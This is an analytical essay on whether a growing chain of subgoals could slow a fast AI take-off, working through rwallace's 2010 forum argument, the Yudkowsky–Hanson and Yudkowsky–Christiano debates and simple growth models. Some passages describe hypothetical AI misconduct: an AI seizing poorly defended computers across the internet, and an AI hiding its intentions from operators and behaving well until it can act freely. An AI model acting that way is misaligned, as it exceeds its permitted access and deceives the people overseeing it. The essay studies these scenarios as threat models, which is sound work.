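# Could a growing chain of subgoals slow a fast AI take-off?

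## Fast take-off and the subgoal objection

A fast take-off is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, leaving governments, companies and everyone else too little time to respond. People who expect one usually think it would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a better AI, and the better AI then does the next round.

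One objection to this forecast is that an AI has to finish many smaller tasks, or subgoals, before it can make a large gain in ability. Each problem it solves may turn out to be a small part of a larger one. If the list of subgoals keeps growing, the AI's extra speed goes into working through it, and progress would stay close to the familiar exponential trend. This form of the objection dates back to an argument on an internet forum in 2010, but the forecast is much older.

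### From Good to Yudkowsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast take-off in a 1965 article. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

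The first step is hard to fault. If people managed to build the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their work, unless they happened to hit on the best possible design. But the argument is the same whether each generation takes an afternoon or a century to design the next, so it doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that some AI would at some point jump far ahead of everything else around it, and that the jump would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. Hanson thought that improvements would spread among many developers rather than accumulate in one machine. A volume by the two men collects the posts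 and a live debate they held in 2011. Yudkowsky's idea became known as "foom", after the noise of something going up very suddenly. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later critique, defines it as a jump from the ability of a single human to that of human civilisation in days or hours.

Nobody at the time had a worked-out model that produced such numbers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper on the same question, quotes Anders Sandberg, who surveyed models of technological speed-up in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Both sides argued largely from examples and analogies, and the subgoal objection developed in the same way.

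### Exponential growth and faster growth

The dispute depends on the difference between two patterns of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when every doubling takes the same amount of time. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way. The number of transistors on a computer chip roughly did too, doubling about every two years for several decades, a trend known as Moore's law. If a quantity C grows at a rate of kC, its doubling time is ln 2 / k, whatever the value of C.

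Yudkowsky expected faster growth, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, because a better AI would get through the next round of research more quickly. As a simple case, suppose an AI twice as capable needs half the time for its next doubling. Capability C then grows at a rate of kC², where k is a constant, and the time needed to get from C to 2C is 1/(2kC), which halves whenever C doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. The infinite series of doublings takes two years in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Ten doublings, an increase of about a thousandfold, take ten years under exponential growth from the same start, but under the faster pattern they finish about 17 hours before the end of the second year.

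The doubling times can shrink much more slowly and still have this effect. If each doubling took only a tenth less time than the last, the infinite series of doublings would take ten times as long as the first. Mathematically, the curve would reach infinity by the end of that time. No physical quantity can do that, so something has to stop the process. People who expect a fast take-off expect it to stop only far above the human level.

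Exponential growth can also be fast. Something that doubles every hour will be over sixteen million times larger after a day. *Why AI may not foom* contains a small model in which the speed of self-improvement depends on how much hardware the AI has and how easy further improvements are to find. In that model, twice the hardware brings upgrades twice as fast, and it matters a great deal whether the resulting doubling time is minutes or years. Anyone who wants to rule out a fast take-off therefore has to show both that the doubling time does not shrink and that it is long to begin with.

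### A rule about doublings

In 2010 a user called rwallace published *The Curve of Capability* on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had founded. He worked on AI and, by his own account, had once believed in foom and tried to design an AI that would be safe if it happened. He had since changed his mind, and he claimed in the subtitle that the universe had already had its one and only foom.

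He argues from a general rule that each doubling of the resources put into something tends to produce the same gain in what it can do. His first example is adding half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga 500 home computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC a few months before writing. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the two felt much the same to him and were about equally useful. His explanation is that each upgrade doubled the computer's memory.

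His numerical example was chess, where each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. He accepted that the curve must eventually flatten because chess is finite, but the pattern holds over a surprisingly wide range, and he added that Go programs had recently begun to follow it. He found the same pattern in writing software and books, where adding a second year of work makes a real difference but adding a single day to the first year doesn't. Space travel fitted the pattern too, since each new feat took many times more energy and labour than the last. So did animal brains, which range from hundreds of neurons in worms to thousands in insects and millions or billions in vertebrates.

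He did not count even the atomic bomb as a break. Nuclear explosives hold about a million times more energy for their weight than chemical ones, but the death tolls at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were similar to that of the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, and the bombs had cost two billion dollars and taken 130,000 people to build. This seems a strained use of the rule, because deaths in one raid are only one way to measure a weapon. A commenter replied that the bomb had changed world politics in a way that more firebombing would not have.

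Chip design is the most important example for self-improving AI, because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. According to rwallace, designing each new generation in the same time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. Since the computers also become twice as powerful, new generations arrive at about the same interval. This is a kind of recursive self-improvement, and it has produced steady exponential growth.

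He allowed one exception, the leap from ape to human, which he attributed to evolution filling in a single missing ability in an otherwise highly developed brain. He did not think AI would repeat it, because researchers had worked on every even slightly promising path and left no comparable gap. Even if there were such a gap, he thought a small group would have trouble getting far ahead of everyone else, because engineers, unlike species, copy one another's inventions.

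Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the claim that the human leap was the only one of its kind had been asserted without support. He also pointed out that fast hardware might already be plentiful before anyone knew how to write a general AI, and that the first such AI could then take over that hardware. Other readers objected to how improvement was measured. One noted that a sound with ten times as much energy seems only a little louder, so anyone who measures by loudness will miss how large the increase was. This objection weakens the memory upgrade example, which relied only on the owner's impression of his computer. It is also relevant to the chess example, because the Elo scale is logarithmic.

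### What the straight line means

A commenter trained in economics noticed that "the same gain" can mean either the same amount each time or the same percentage each time. If each doubling of resources (R) adds a fixed amount of capability (C), then C equals a constant plus b times log R, which is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale (equal steps for equal multiples) for resources only. If each doubling adds a fixed percentage, C is proportional to R to the power b, and the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. The gap between the two grows very quickly. If capability starts at 1 and resources double twenty times, capability ends at 21 when each doubling adds 1, and above a million when each adds 100 per cent.

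Chess can illustrate either reading. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points to a program's rating, it also multiplies the program's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8. After ten doublings, the rating is 1,000 points higher and the odds are roughly 300 times better.

In reply, rwallace said he meant a straight line on a log-log graph, where both axes are logarithmic. His clearest example was perhaps chip design, where repeated doublings of input give repeated doublings of output. He was arguing against steeper growth, such as each doubling taking half as long as the previous one.

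This made the rule definite enough to test. Another commenter pointed out that a smooth curve bending upward on the log-log graph would refute it. If he was wrong, rwallace said, people should be able to get sustained faster-than-exponential improvement wherever they fed a process its own output. His examples were programming tools, chip design and Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb. He thought all the evidence so far supported him.

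Yet a straight line on that graph does not by itself imply exponential growth, because the graph relates capability to resources and doesn't show time. To work out growth over time, suppose the AI does all the research, so that total research effort grows at a rate proportional to the AI's capability. If each doubling of total effort doubles capability, growth is exponential. If each doubling of effort quadruples capability, the line is still straight but steeper, and growth is explosive, with each doubling of effort taking half as long as the last. When rwallace described a system that develops itself, he inferred smooth exponential growth directly from the straight line. That inference also needs the premise that each doubling of effort at most doubles capability.

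Chip design would support that premise if it resembled self-improving AI closely enough, but several commenters doubted that it did. Human engineers still did much of the thinking, so the main limits on the pace lay largely outside the part that was improving. One commenter argued that once AI takes over from the engineers, there is no guarantee that another obstacle outside the improving part will have the same effect. In reply, rwallace said that there will always be such an obstacle, if only because knowledge ultimately comes from real-world feedback. A reader who worked on chip-design software gave him some support, reporting that the programs' running time was a major hold-up in designing the next generation. If so, computers as well as people were already limiting the pace.

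Still, the existing doubling times come from work done at human speed. An applied mathematician among the commenters illustrated this with a deliberately absurd calculation. If human minds were copied into computers and ran a thousand times faster than the originals, and Moore's law held in their subjective time, they would double their speed in about a day, then again in half a day, and reach infinite speed by the end of the second day. He did not believe this would happen, and he was sceptical of endless self-improvement generally. He argued that nobody can infer the future pace of Moore's law from its past pace once the researchers themselves speed up.

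### "A 5% subgoal"

The exchange that produced the subgoal objection began when a commenter on *The Curve of Capability* raised a different complaint. He wrote that extra computing power may bring modest gains, but new algorithms often help much more. He cited a famous factoring challenge that was solved with new algorithms far sooner than faster chips alone would have allowed. He argued that an AI that was a very good mathematician might find many such algorithms and so might plausibly "go foom", or take off fast.

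In reply, rwallace appealed to a general form of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole. A new algorithm may make a task vastly easier, but if that task was only 5% of the total problem, even an infinite speed-up improves the whole by about 5%. He thought this explained why ordinary people have heard of Moore's law but not of any algorithm.

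The applied mathematician objected that in many cases a breakthrough had solved most of a problem, and said that his own field was full of such cases. The subgoal objection depends on rwallace's reply. He granted the cases but called the pattern "fractal", meaning that it repeats at every scale. For every problem of that sort, he wrote, there is a bigger problem of which the first was "a 5% subgoal".

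When another reader asked rwallace why his rule should hold at all, he admitted that he had no rigorous model and offered a two-part sketch. Finding a solution tends to be exponentially hard even where checking one is easy, and this gives the curve its shape. Amdahl's law makes the curve robust, because a breakthrough that beats the curve in one subproblem is averaged out at the next level up. The nested subgoals are therefore half of his explanation for the entire pattern, and without them a good enough algorithm could beat the curve.

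The applied mathematician objected that one can always invent a larger problem B in which a perfect solution to problem A is only 5%, but A remains solved, with all the consequences that follow. In his view, rwallace was relabelling things so that the goalposts moved automatically. This is right as a reply to rwallace's wording. A bigger problem exists for every problem anyone has ever solved, including those whose solution changed a great deal at once, so we can't infer from its existence how fast the next solution will come.

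A third reader thought rwallace must have meant that an AI would have to work through an expanding set of subgoals, and that these would be enough to slow it down to the exponential growth everyone was used to. He added that this was a much stronger claim than the one rwallace had written, and that it would need more discussion to be meaningful.

In the same thread, rwallace conceded that a programmer who looks closely enough can find infinite speed-ups, as when he deletes code he no longer needs. To show that his argument was falsifiable, he named a discovery that would refute it: a practical method for quickly solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The commenters then turned to the theory of quantum computers, and none of them worked out how fast the subgoals would have to multiply to hold a self-improving AI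 to the old pace.

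## How a growing chain of subgoals would slow self-improvement

A self-improving AI will keep a steady pace only if its workload grows as fast as its research speed. If a gain in ability doubles the AI's speed, the next gain of the same size has to take twice as much work, or the AI will reach it sooner than the last one. Chip design had this balance, as rwallace described it.

### A model with two growth factors

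The model below is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured its two main numbers for an AI that does all its own research, and in reality both would probably change over time.

Suppose an AI takes over all the research on improving itself, and its first doubling of capability takes time T₀. Each doubling multiplies the AI's research speed by s and the work required for the next doubling by g, where "work" means the amount of research the original AI would have had to do. Time is work divided by speed, so the second doubling takes T₀ × g/s, the third takes T₀ × (g/s)², and the nth doubling after the first takes T₀ × (g/s)ⁿ.

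If g is smaller than s, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is faster than exponential. If g equals s, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If g is larger than s, each doubling takes longer and growth is slower than exponential.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a chain that does not grow, in an example that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells. Computers take two years to double in speed. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole series ends after four years. Here s is 2 because each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, and g is 1 because each doubling takes the same amount of research. Real chip-making has needed more and more labour and money to keep up its pace, so its g has been above 1.

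Simulations of take-offs use much the same arithmetic. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) multiply each doubling time for AI software by a factor to get the next. The factor depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra research labour helps. They combine these two influences into the returns to research, r, the number of times the software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. When s is 2, r is 1 if g is 2, and about 1.7 if g is 1.5.

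The table shows the effect of different values of g when s is 2 and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain.

| Growth in work per doubling (g) | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 1.5 | 3.8 years | 4 weeks |
| 1.9 | 8.0 years | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 2.1 | 12.6 years | 19 months |
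| 3 | 113 years | 38 years |

A growing chain slows self-improvement substantially well before it reaches balance. With g at 1.5, the AI still accelerates, but it takes nearly twice as long to achieve the thousandfold gain as it would if the work didn't grow. With g at 1.9, it takes eight years, and anyone with rough measurements could easily mistake its progress for a steady exponential.

Even if the chain does not grow, the take-off in this example lasts about two years. The total is always just under twice the length of the first doubling, so to finish within a week, an AI would have to complete its first doubling in about three and a half days. A take-off lasting days therefore needs either a very short first doubling or a sudden jump, in addition to feedback.

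Yudkowsky described one such jump in *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson. In his scenario, an AI calculates that its planned improvements would take fifty years, so it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and the one-year first doubling in the table to about five weeks.

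The two-year figure also depends on when we start counting. The count starts when the AI takes over the research, which could happen while the AI is still worse than people at many other things. With g at 1, the last five doublings increase capability 32-fold in only 22 days. If the AI passed the human level just before those doublings, people would see a fast take-off after a slow approach.

### The keyhole

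In the same post Yudkowsky argued that a gradual take-off would require a coincidence. He thought that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, the process should either peter out or explode. A gentle take-off would need a law of diminishing returns that exactly cancelled the feedback, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He wrote that anyone who makes up such a law might as well give it bumps in exactly the right places to keep the curve smooth through every change of hardware. Moore's law was exponential with people doing the research, but "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" with the improving computers doing it. A wiki entry calls this the *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*.

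In the model, the keyhole is the condition that g equals s. Economists make a similar point about equations in which capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth is exponential only when that power is exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge" solution.

Yudkowsky is right if growth can continue without end, because even a small excess of s over g eventually makes the doubling time arbitrarily short. If g is 1.9 and s is 2, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. The doubling time halves after thirteen or fourteen doublings, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in 20 years.

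But the subgoal objection needs growth to stay exponential only between human ability and the level at which AI becomes dangerous, or until the possible improvements run out. Over ten doublings, any g between 1.9 and 2.1 gives a total between 8.0 and 12.6 years, which is close enough to the ten years of exact balance for most purposes. If each of the ten doublings only has to take about four weeks or longer, g can be as low as 1.5. For twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, that minimum rises to about 1.75.

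The growth factor g doesn't have to stay constant either. Suppose it starts at 1.6 and rises by 0.1 with each doubling, because the AI makes the easy improvements first. The doublings get shorter until g reaches 2 and then get longer again. Although nothing holds g at 2, all ten doublings take between seven months and a year each, for a total of 7.2 years. Davidson and Houlden build a similar decline into their simulations by lowering the returns to research a little with every doubling, until they reach zero at a ceiling on how good software can get. If the returns start above 1, progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

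Near balance would therefore be enough, but none of this is a reason to expect it. If s is 2, g could be 1.2, in which case self-improvement would accelerate strongly, or it could be 4, in which case self-improvement would almost stop.

The existing trend is not evidence that s will be close to g. Suppose capability has been doubling every year while the number of human researchers has grown by 50% a year, and that a larger workforce gets through proportionally more research. Each doubling must then have taken 1.5 times as much work as the last, so g is 1.5. When the AI takes over, the speed it gains from its own improvements replaces the growth of the workforce, and that gain need not be 50% per doubling. If its speed doubles each time instead, progress accelerates even though the chain grows just as before. Yudkowsky's remark about Moore's law was sound on this point. Extending the trend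 requires an argument that s will be close to g, which rwallace did not give.

Yudkowsky also doubted in the post that any mathematics could predict the course of a take-off, because jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls would disturb it and the feedback would magnify small irregularities. A commenter called Phil asked how he could then know that a smooth course was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go differs from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on the size of the keyhole, which isn't especially small over ten doublings.

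He then restated his prediction, saying that human timescales are a tiny part of all possible timescales, so from our point of view an AI will be either extremely slow or extremely fast. This argument is about T₀ rather than the ratio of g to s, since an AI with g and s in perfect balance could still double every hour. Phil replied that people will do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that it will then rely for a time on the human economy for things like parts. That gives some reason to expect the first doubling to happen at roughly a human pace, although it is little guide to the tenth.

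### What growth equations can settle

*Why AI may not foom* treats exponential or slower growth as a real possibility, and its rule for steady exponential growth is the s = 2 case of the model. The paper starts from a hypothetical list of every possible improvement to an AI's software, with the factor by which each multiplies performance and the intellectual labour it takes. The AI first makes the improvements that give the most gain for the labour. The paper then sorts the list into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. For the doubling time to stay constant, each tier has to be about twice as difficult as the one before. Growth is faster than exponential if the difficulty rises by less than that, and slower if it rises by more. One very good idea can span several tiers.

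*Why AI may not foom* also contains an estimate of the pace. Its author supposes that AI research began in 2000 and that in 2080 it produces an AI as good as all the world's AI researchers put together. The AI's software then represents 80 years of their work, and the AI adds one more such year every year. That is growth of 1/80, or about 1.3%, a year, and he gives the doubling time as around 58 years. (The exact figure is nearer 55.)

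This calculation assumes the balance between g and s that it seems to demonstrate. It measures software quality in years of research, so each year of research adds the same amount, and each doubling takes twice as many years of research as the last. An AI with twice the quality also works twice as fast, so g and s are both 2 from the start. The long doubling time comes from another assumption, that the AI begins at the combined pace of the human researchers. In the same model, progress is proportional to hardware, so four times as many computers would cut the 58 years to about 15. The essay accepts that more hardware would speed the AI up and recommends keeping it from getting more.

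The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a more general equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the effort is proportional to the AI's own intelligence, the pattern of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) shows that constant recalcitrance leads to exponential growth, whereas recalcitrance that rises in step with intelligence leads to at most linear growth. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through the case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.

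In the model, these three cases have g at 2, 4 and 1, all with s at 2. Constant recalcitrance still means a growing chain, because going from 100 to 200 units of intelligence takes twice as many steps as going from 50 to 100. Each doubling therefore takes twice the work even when no single unit gets harder to add. So a chain can grow fast enough for balance without any individual problem becoming more difficult, as long as each unit of intelligence always takes the same amount of work. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled with the equation.

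The shape of the curve also doesn't determine how worried anyone should be. Benthall provisionally accepted that exponential growth would be an intelligence explosion, so he looked for reasons to expect something slower. *Why AI may not foom* concluded that exponential growth would probably be gentle, because it put the doubling time at decades. Benthall did not consider rising recalcitrance a decisive argument against an explosion.

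A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* called the use of such schematic equations "horrifically bad" and thought that a simple check of the units would show they were meaningless. He read Yudkowsky as claiming only that nobody has a reason in advance to expect an AI to improve at a speed people can react to.

The complaint about units is fair, because intelligence has no agreed unit. It matters less for the ratio g/s, which compares two lengths of time, but we still have to define a doubling. In chess, choosing between Elo points and odds changes what kind of curve we call a program's progress, but not the date on which it first beats the world champion. It is therefore safer to ask how long an AI will take to reach a definite ability than whether its growth is "really" exponential.

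Forecasters have already corrected their own assumptions about this ratio. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, relied on a take-off model in which each doubling of how much AI speeds up AI software research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same forecasters give a new middle estimate in which each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. This estimate counts only improvements in the AI's judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them, and leaves out growth in computing power and further gains in coding. At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about three times as long as the first one alone, and at 1.2 they take 26 times as long. The forecasters are far from sure of the new figure, and successive doublings still got faster in 38% of their simulations.

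They also found a mistake in the earlier work's prediction of when AI would automate coding. They had unknowingly assumed that improvements in software efficiency do not get harder to achieve, which amounts to setting g at 1. Correcting this and lowering their estimate of how much early AI speeds up research made their middle date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

### More steps, harder steps and steps in sequence

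"A growing chain of subgoals" can mean that the AI has more steps to take, that each step is harder, or that more of the steps must be done in sequence. Each affects the model differently, and an AI would have different ways to work around each.

More steps mean more total work, and *Why AI may not foom* gives a reason to expect more steps. If intelligence depends on many separate components, upgrading one does little for the whole, so a large gain requires radical improvements to almost all of them. But if the components are independent, the AI can assign a copy of itself to each, and with enough computers it could complete a hundred such upgrades in the time one takes.

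Harder steps also add to the total work, but the AI cannot always divide them among copies of itself so easily. Benthall suggests that an AI might find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer and longer for each new one. Copies can search in different places, but they will sometimes duplicate one another's work, and a hard idea may be impossible to split into parts.

The two kinds of growth multiply. If every doubling requires 1.4 times as many steps as the last and each step takes 1.4 times as much work, g is 1.96, almost enough to balance an s of 2. Someone who tracked only the number of steps, or only their difficulty, would badly underestimate g.

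Steps that must be done in sequence reduce the benefit of having more workers, even when they add no work. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* thought that one clever person with a hundred days would do better on most tasks than a hundred clever people with one day, and probably better than a thousand. Davidson and Houlden make the same point with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. In their middle estimate, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast, partly because the researchers get in one another's way and partly because they have no more computing power for experiments.

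In the model, s is lower if an AI's improvements mainly let it run more copies. If doubling the copies makes research 1.5 times as fast, a g of 1.5 is enough to keep growth exponential, so a much slower-growing chain can still prevent acceleration. If s is 1.2, as in Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, ten doublings take about five times as long in total as the first one, even if the chain doesn't grow. When s is 2, they take about twice as long as the first. An AI that thinks faster instead of running more copies avoids much of this slowdown, because it also finishes sequential reasoning sooner.

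Faster thinking doesn't shorten a step that takes a fixed time, such as a physical experiment. Suppose s is 2, g is 1, the first doubling takes a year of research, and every doubling also includes a month of waiting that nothing can shorten. Ten doublings then take 2.8 years instead of 2.0. The doubling time falls quickly at first but can never drop below a month, so growth settles into an exponential with a doubling every month, which multiplies capability by about four thousand each year.

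## Stronger and weaker versions of the claim

If an AI's capability doubled every month, rwallace would be right about the shape of the curve, but people who feared a fast take-off would have no reason to worry less.

The claims in the 2010 thread differed in strength. rwallace wrote that every problem is a small subgoal of a bigger one, without mentioning speed. Elsewhere in the thread, he predicted that self-improvement would never exceed steady exponential growth. A reader who tried to restate his argument went further and took the subgoals to limit an AI to the exponential growth everyone was used to. We can separate five versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest.

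| Version | Claim | What would refute it | What follows for danger if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Every problem is part of some bigger problem | A problem that belongs to no bigger one | Nothing |
| Delay | Subgoals will cost a self-improving AI some time | A large gain in ability that takes no intermediate work | Very little, since the delay could be an hour |
| No-acceleration | The chain grows at least as fast as the AI's research speed, so growth is at most exponential | Doubling times that keep shrinking after AI has taken over the research | No runaway growth, but capability could still double every day |
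| Same-trend | Growth stays close to the exponential rate that held before AI took over the research | A doubling time that drops well below the old one, even if it then stops shrinking | AI's general ability gives people about as much warning as the old trend would |
| Every-route | The same-trend version holds on every path by which an AI could become dangerous | One path on which a dangerous ability runs far ahead of the trend | No sudden leap into danger, though a steady approach can still end badly |

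Each version in the table implies the versions above it, with a small exception. An AI's progress could stay "close to" the trend even if it sped up slightly over ten doublings, which would make the no-acceleration version false. Each step down the table requires a new premise.

### From a bigger problem to a slower AI

The containment version is almost impossible to refute because someone can always invent a bigger problem, as the applied mathematician objected. But a bigger problem slows an AI down only if the AI has to solve it.

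Sometimes an AI does have to go through the slow steps. In a debate about take-off speeds with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual take-off, Yudkowsky said that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). If an AI designed one in an hour, the epidemic would therefore end only slightly sooner.

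Factoring large numbers is a small part of mathematics, which is a small part of science. Yet if an AI wants to read encrypted messages that are protected only by the difficulty of factoring, it can do so by factoring quickly, without solving the rest of science. So the delay version needs a premise that the containment version lacks, namely that the AI must finish certain further tasks before its next gain in ability, and that these take time.

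Even with that premise, the pace depends on how much each solution speeds up the AI, as well as on rwallace's figure of 5%. If each problem is 5% of the next, an AI solving them in turn faces 20 times as much work at every step. If each solution also makes the AI 20 times faster, every step takes the same amount of time. If it makes the AI 40 times faster, each step takes half as long as the one before. The delay version is true in both cases, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump lasting weeks or hours. The no-acceleration version needs evidence that the work grows by at least as large a factor as the AI's speed.

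It also needs more than a proof that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where the curve would reach infinity on a definite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the "generation time", the time for one trip round the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. But the paper also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches an asymptote.

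A proof that a literal singularity is impossible would not rule out explosive growth. Suppose every round of self-improvement takes a month. The first round doubles the AI's capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. Capability is finite on every date because the rounds never get shorter, but after ten months it has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion.

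### The jump when AI takes over

Suppose capability has been doubling every 12 months under human researchers. AI copies then replace them and do the same research ten times as fast. After that, the chain of subgoals grows in step with any further gain in speed. Growth is exponential both before and after the switch, as the no-acceleration version requires. But the doubling time has fallen from 12 months to 1.2, or about five weeks, so ten doublings that would have taken ten years now take one year.

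The chain could keep growth on the old trend only if the work needed for the next doubling rose tenfold when AI took over, on top of its usual growth, to offset the one-off gain. That seems unlikely, because the difficulty of the next idea doesn't depend on who is looking for it. Something else could offset the gain, such as experiments that take as long as they always did, but a defender of the same-trend version would have to identify it and show that it is large enough.

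A chain that grows faster than the AI's speed would eventually cancel the gain, but perhaps not soon enough to matter. If each doubling after the switch takes 20% longer than the one before, growth is slower than exponential, which is more than the no-acceleration version requires. It would still take about thirteen doublings for the doubling time to rise from five weeks back to a year. By then the AI would be about eight thousand times as capable as it was at the switch, and it would have taken a little under five years to get there instead of thirteen.

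The applied mathematician in the 2010 thread saw this problem. He thought that moving human minds onto computers would bring "a huge one-off explosion in capability". He believed this would be enough for a fast take-off, and that the case for making AI safe would still hold even if self-modifying AIs stopped improving after one or two rounds.

In reply, rwallace accepted that a speed-up of thousands of times, though not millions, might come eventually, but he denied that it would come as a single event. He argued that the first copied minds would need a great deal of debugging and would run orders of magnitude slower than the originals, so people would spend a long time just getting them up to normal speed. This is a fair answer for copied brains, but a weaker one for software that already works faster than a person when it first becomes good enough to do the research.

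A gradual switch would also be hard to interpret while it was happening. If AI took over the research bit by bit and the tenfold gain arrived evenly over ten years, research speed would rise by an extra 26% a year. Observers would see doubling times shrink each year and might conclude that the no-acceleration version was false. They could not tell whether it was until the handover was complete, because a one-off gain spread over a decade looks like continuing acceleration until it ends. People would have more notice than with a sudden switch, but the doubling time would still fall to about five weeks, so the same-trend version would be false.

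### General progress and particular dangers

Even if AI's general ability keeps to the old trend, one ability can leap ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. He argued that it broke the trend in Go-playing strength while adding little innovation to existing AI technology. That leap harmed nobody, but an ability that matters more could leap ahead in the same way, or an AI could find a shortcut around most of the chain. A single case would refute the every-route version, which makes it by far the hardest of the five to establish.

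The every-route version doesn't guarantee a visible warning either. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It expects them to catch it, so it does nothing suspicious. A slightly better AI, perhaps only hours later, can hide everything and is free to act. The ability to deceive has risen smoothly and on trend, but the operators see good behaviour until it is too late. How likely this is depends on what the AI wants and how closely people watch it, neither of which can be inferred from the growth rate.

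### How slow is slow enough?

The time available for a response is roughly the number of doublings between the first clear warning and serious danger, multiplied by the doubling time. Nobody knows the number of doublings. If it were ten, people would have 20 years at 24 months per doubling, 10 years at 12 months and 3.3 years at 4 months. Some current measures of AI progress double about every 4 months. Twenty years is long enough to found institutions and train people to work in them, but 3.3 years is shorter than one American presidential term. So even if the same-trend version is right and AI never speeds up the trend, a fast enough trend leaves little time to respond.

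Writers disagree on what counts as a slow take-off. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a slow take-off as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. On that scale, all the figures above are moderate except the 20 years.

Christiano proposed a different test in 2018, based on world economic output. Take-off is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

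Even a take-off that counts as slow by this test would be very fast. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. But a slow take-off would include a period of warning, in which AI has already transformed the economy but has not yet reached its full power. Christiano expected this because he thought merely very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI and would have effects almost as large.

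It also means that a slow take-off can bring more near-term progress than a fast one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that if the two curves end at the same date, the slow one is higher at every point before then because it starts to climb earlier. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He argued that the date when superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow take-off usually also expect AI's big effects to come later, counting from today. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Christiano's is about how much AI will have changed before the final stage and Yudkowsky's is about when that stage will come.

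### Can world output show a take-off coming?

Yudkowsky's main objection was that world output would give no warning. He thought the economy would most likely keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Regulation and habit would keep output on trend until then. For example, even if an AI could drive a car, it couldn't put its cars on the road without also persuading the officials who license them.

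He also rejected the inference that a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance, because knowing that engineering differs from evolution isn't enough to predict which curve engineering will follow.

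His examples show that small technical steps sometimes have very large effects, but not that this is the usual pattern or that it will hold for AI. His forecast is also hard to check in advance, since he expects ordinary growth almost to the end. The main early evidence against it could be AI earning so much that output rises above its trend while people are still in charge.

The test is also odd if Yudkowsky is right. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come first, as long as an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about accounting. Output is probably a workable measure if someone can put a dollar value on what AIs build for themselves after wiping out humanity.

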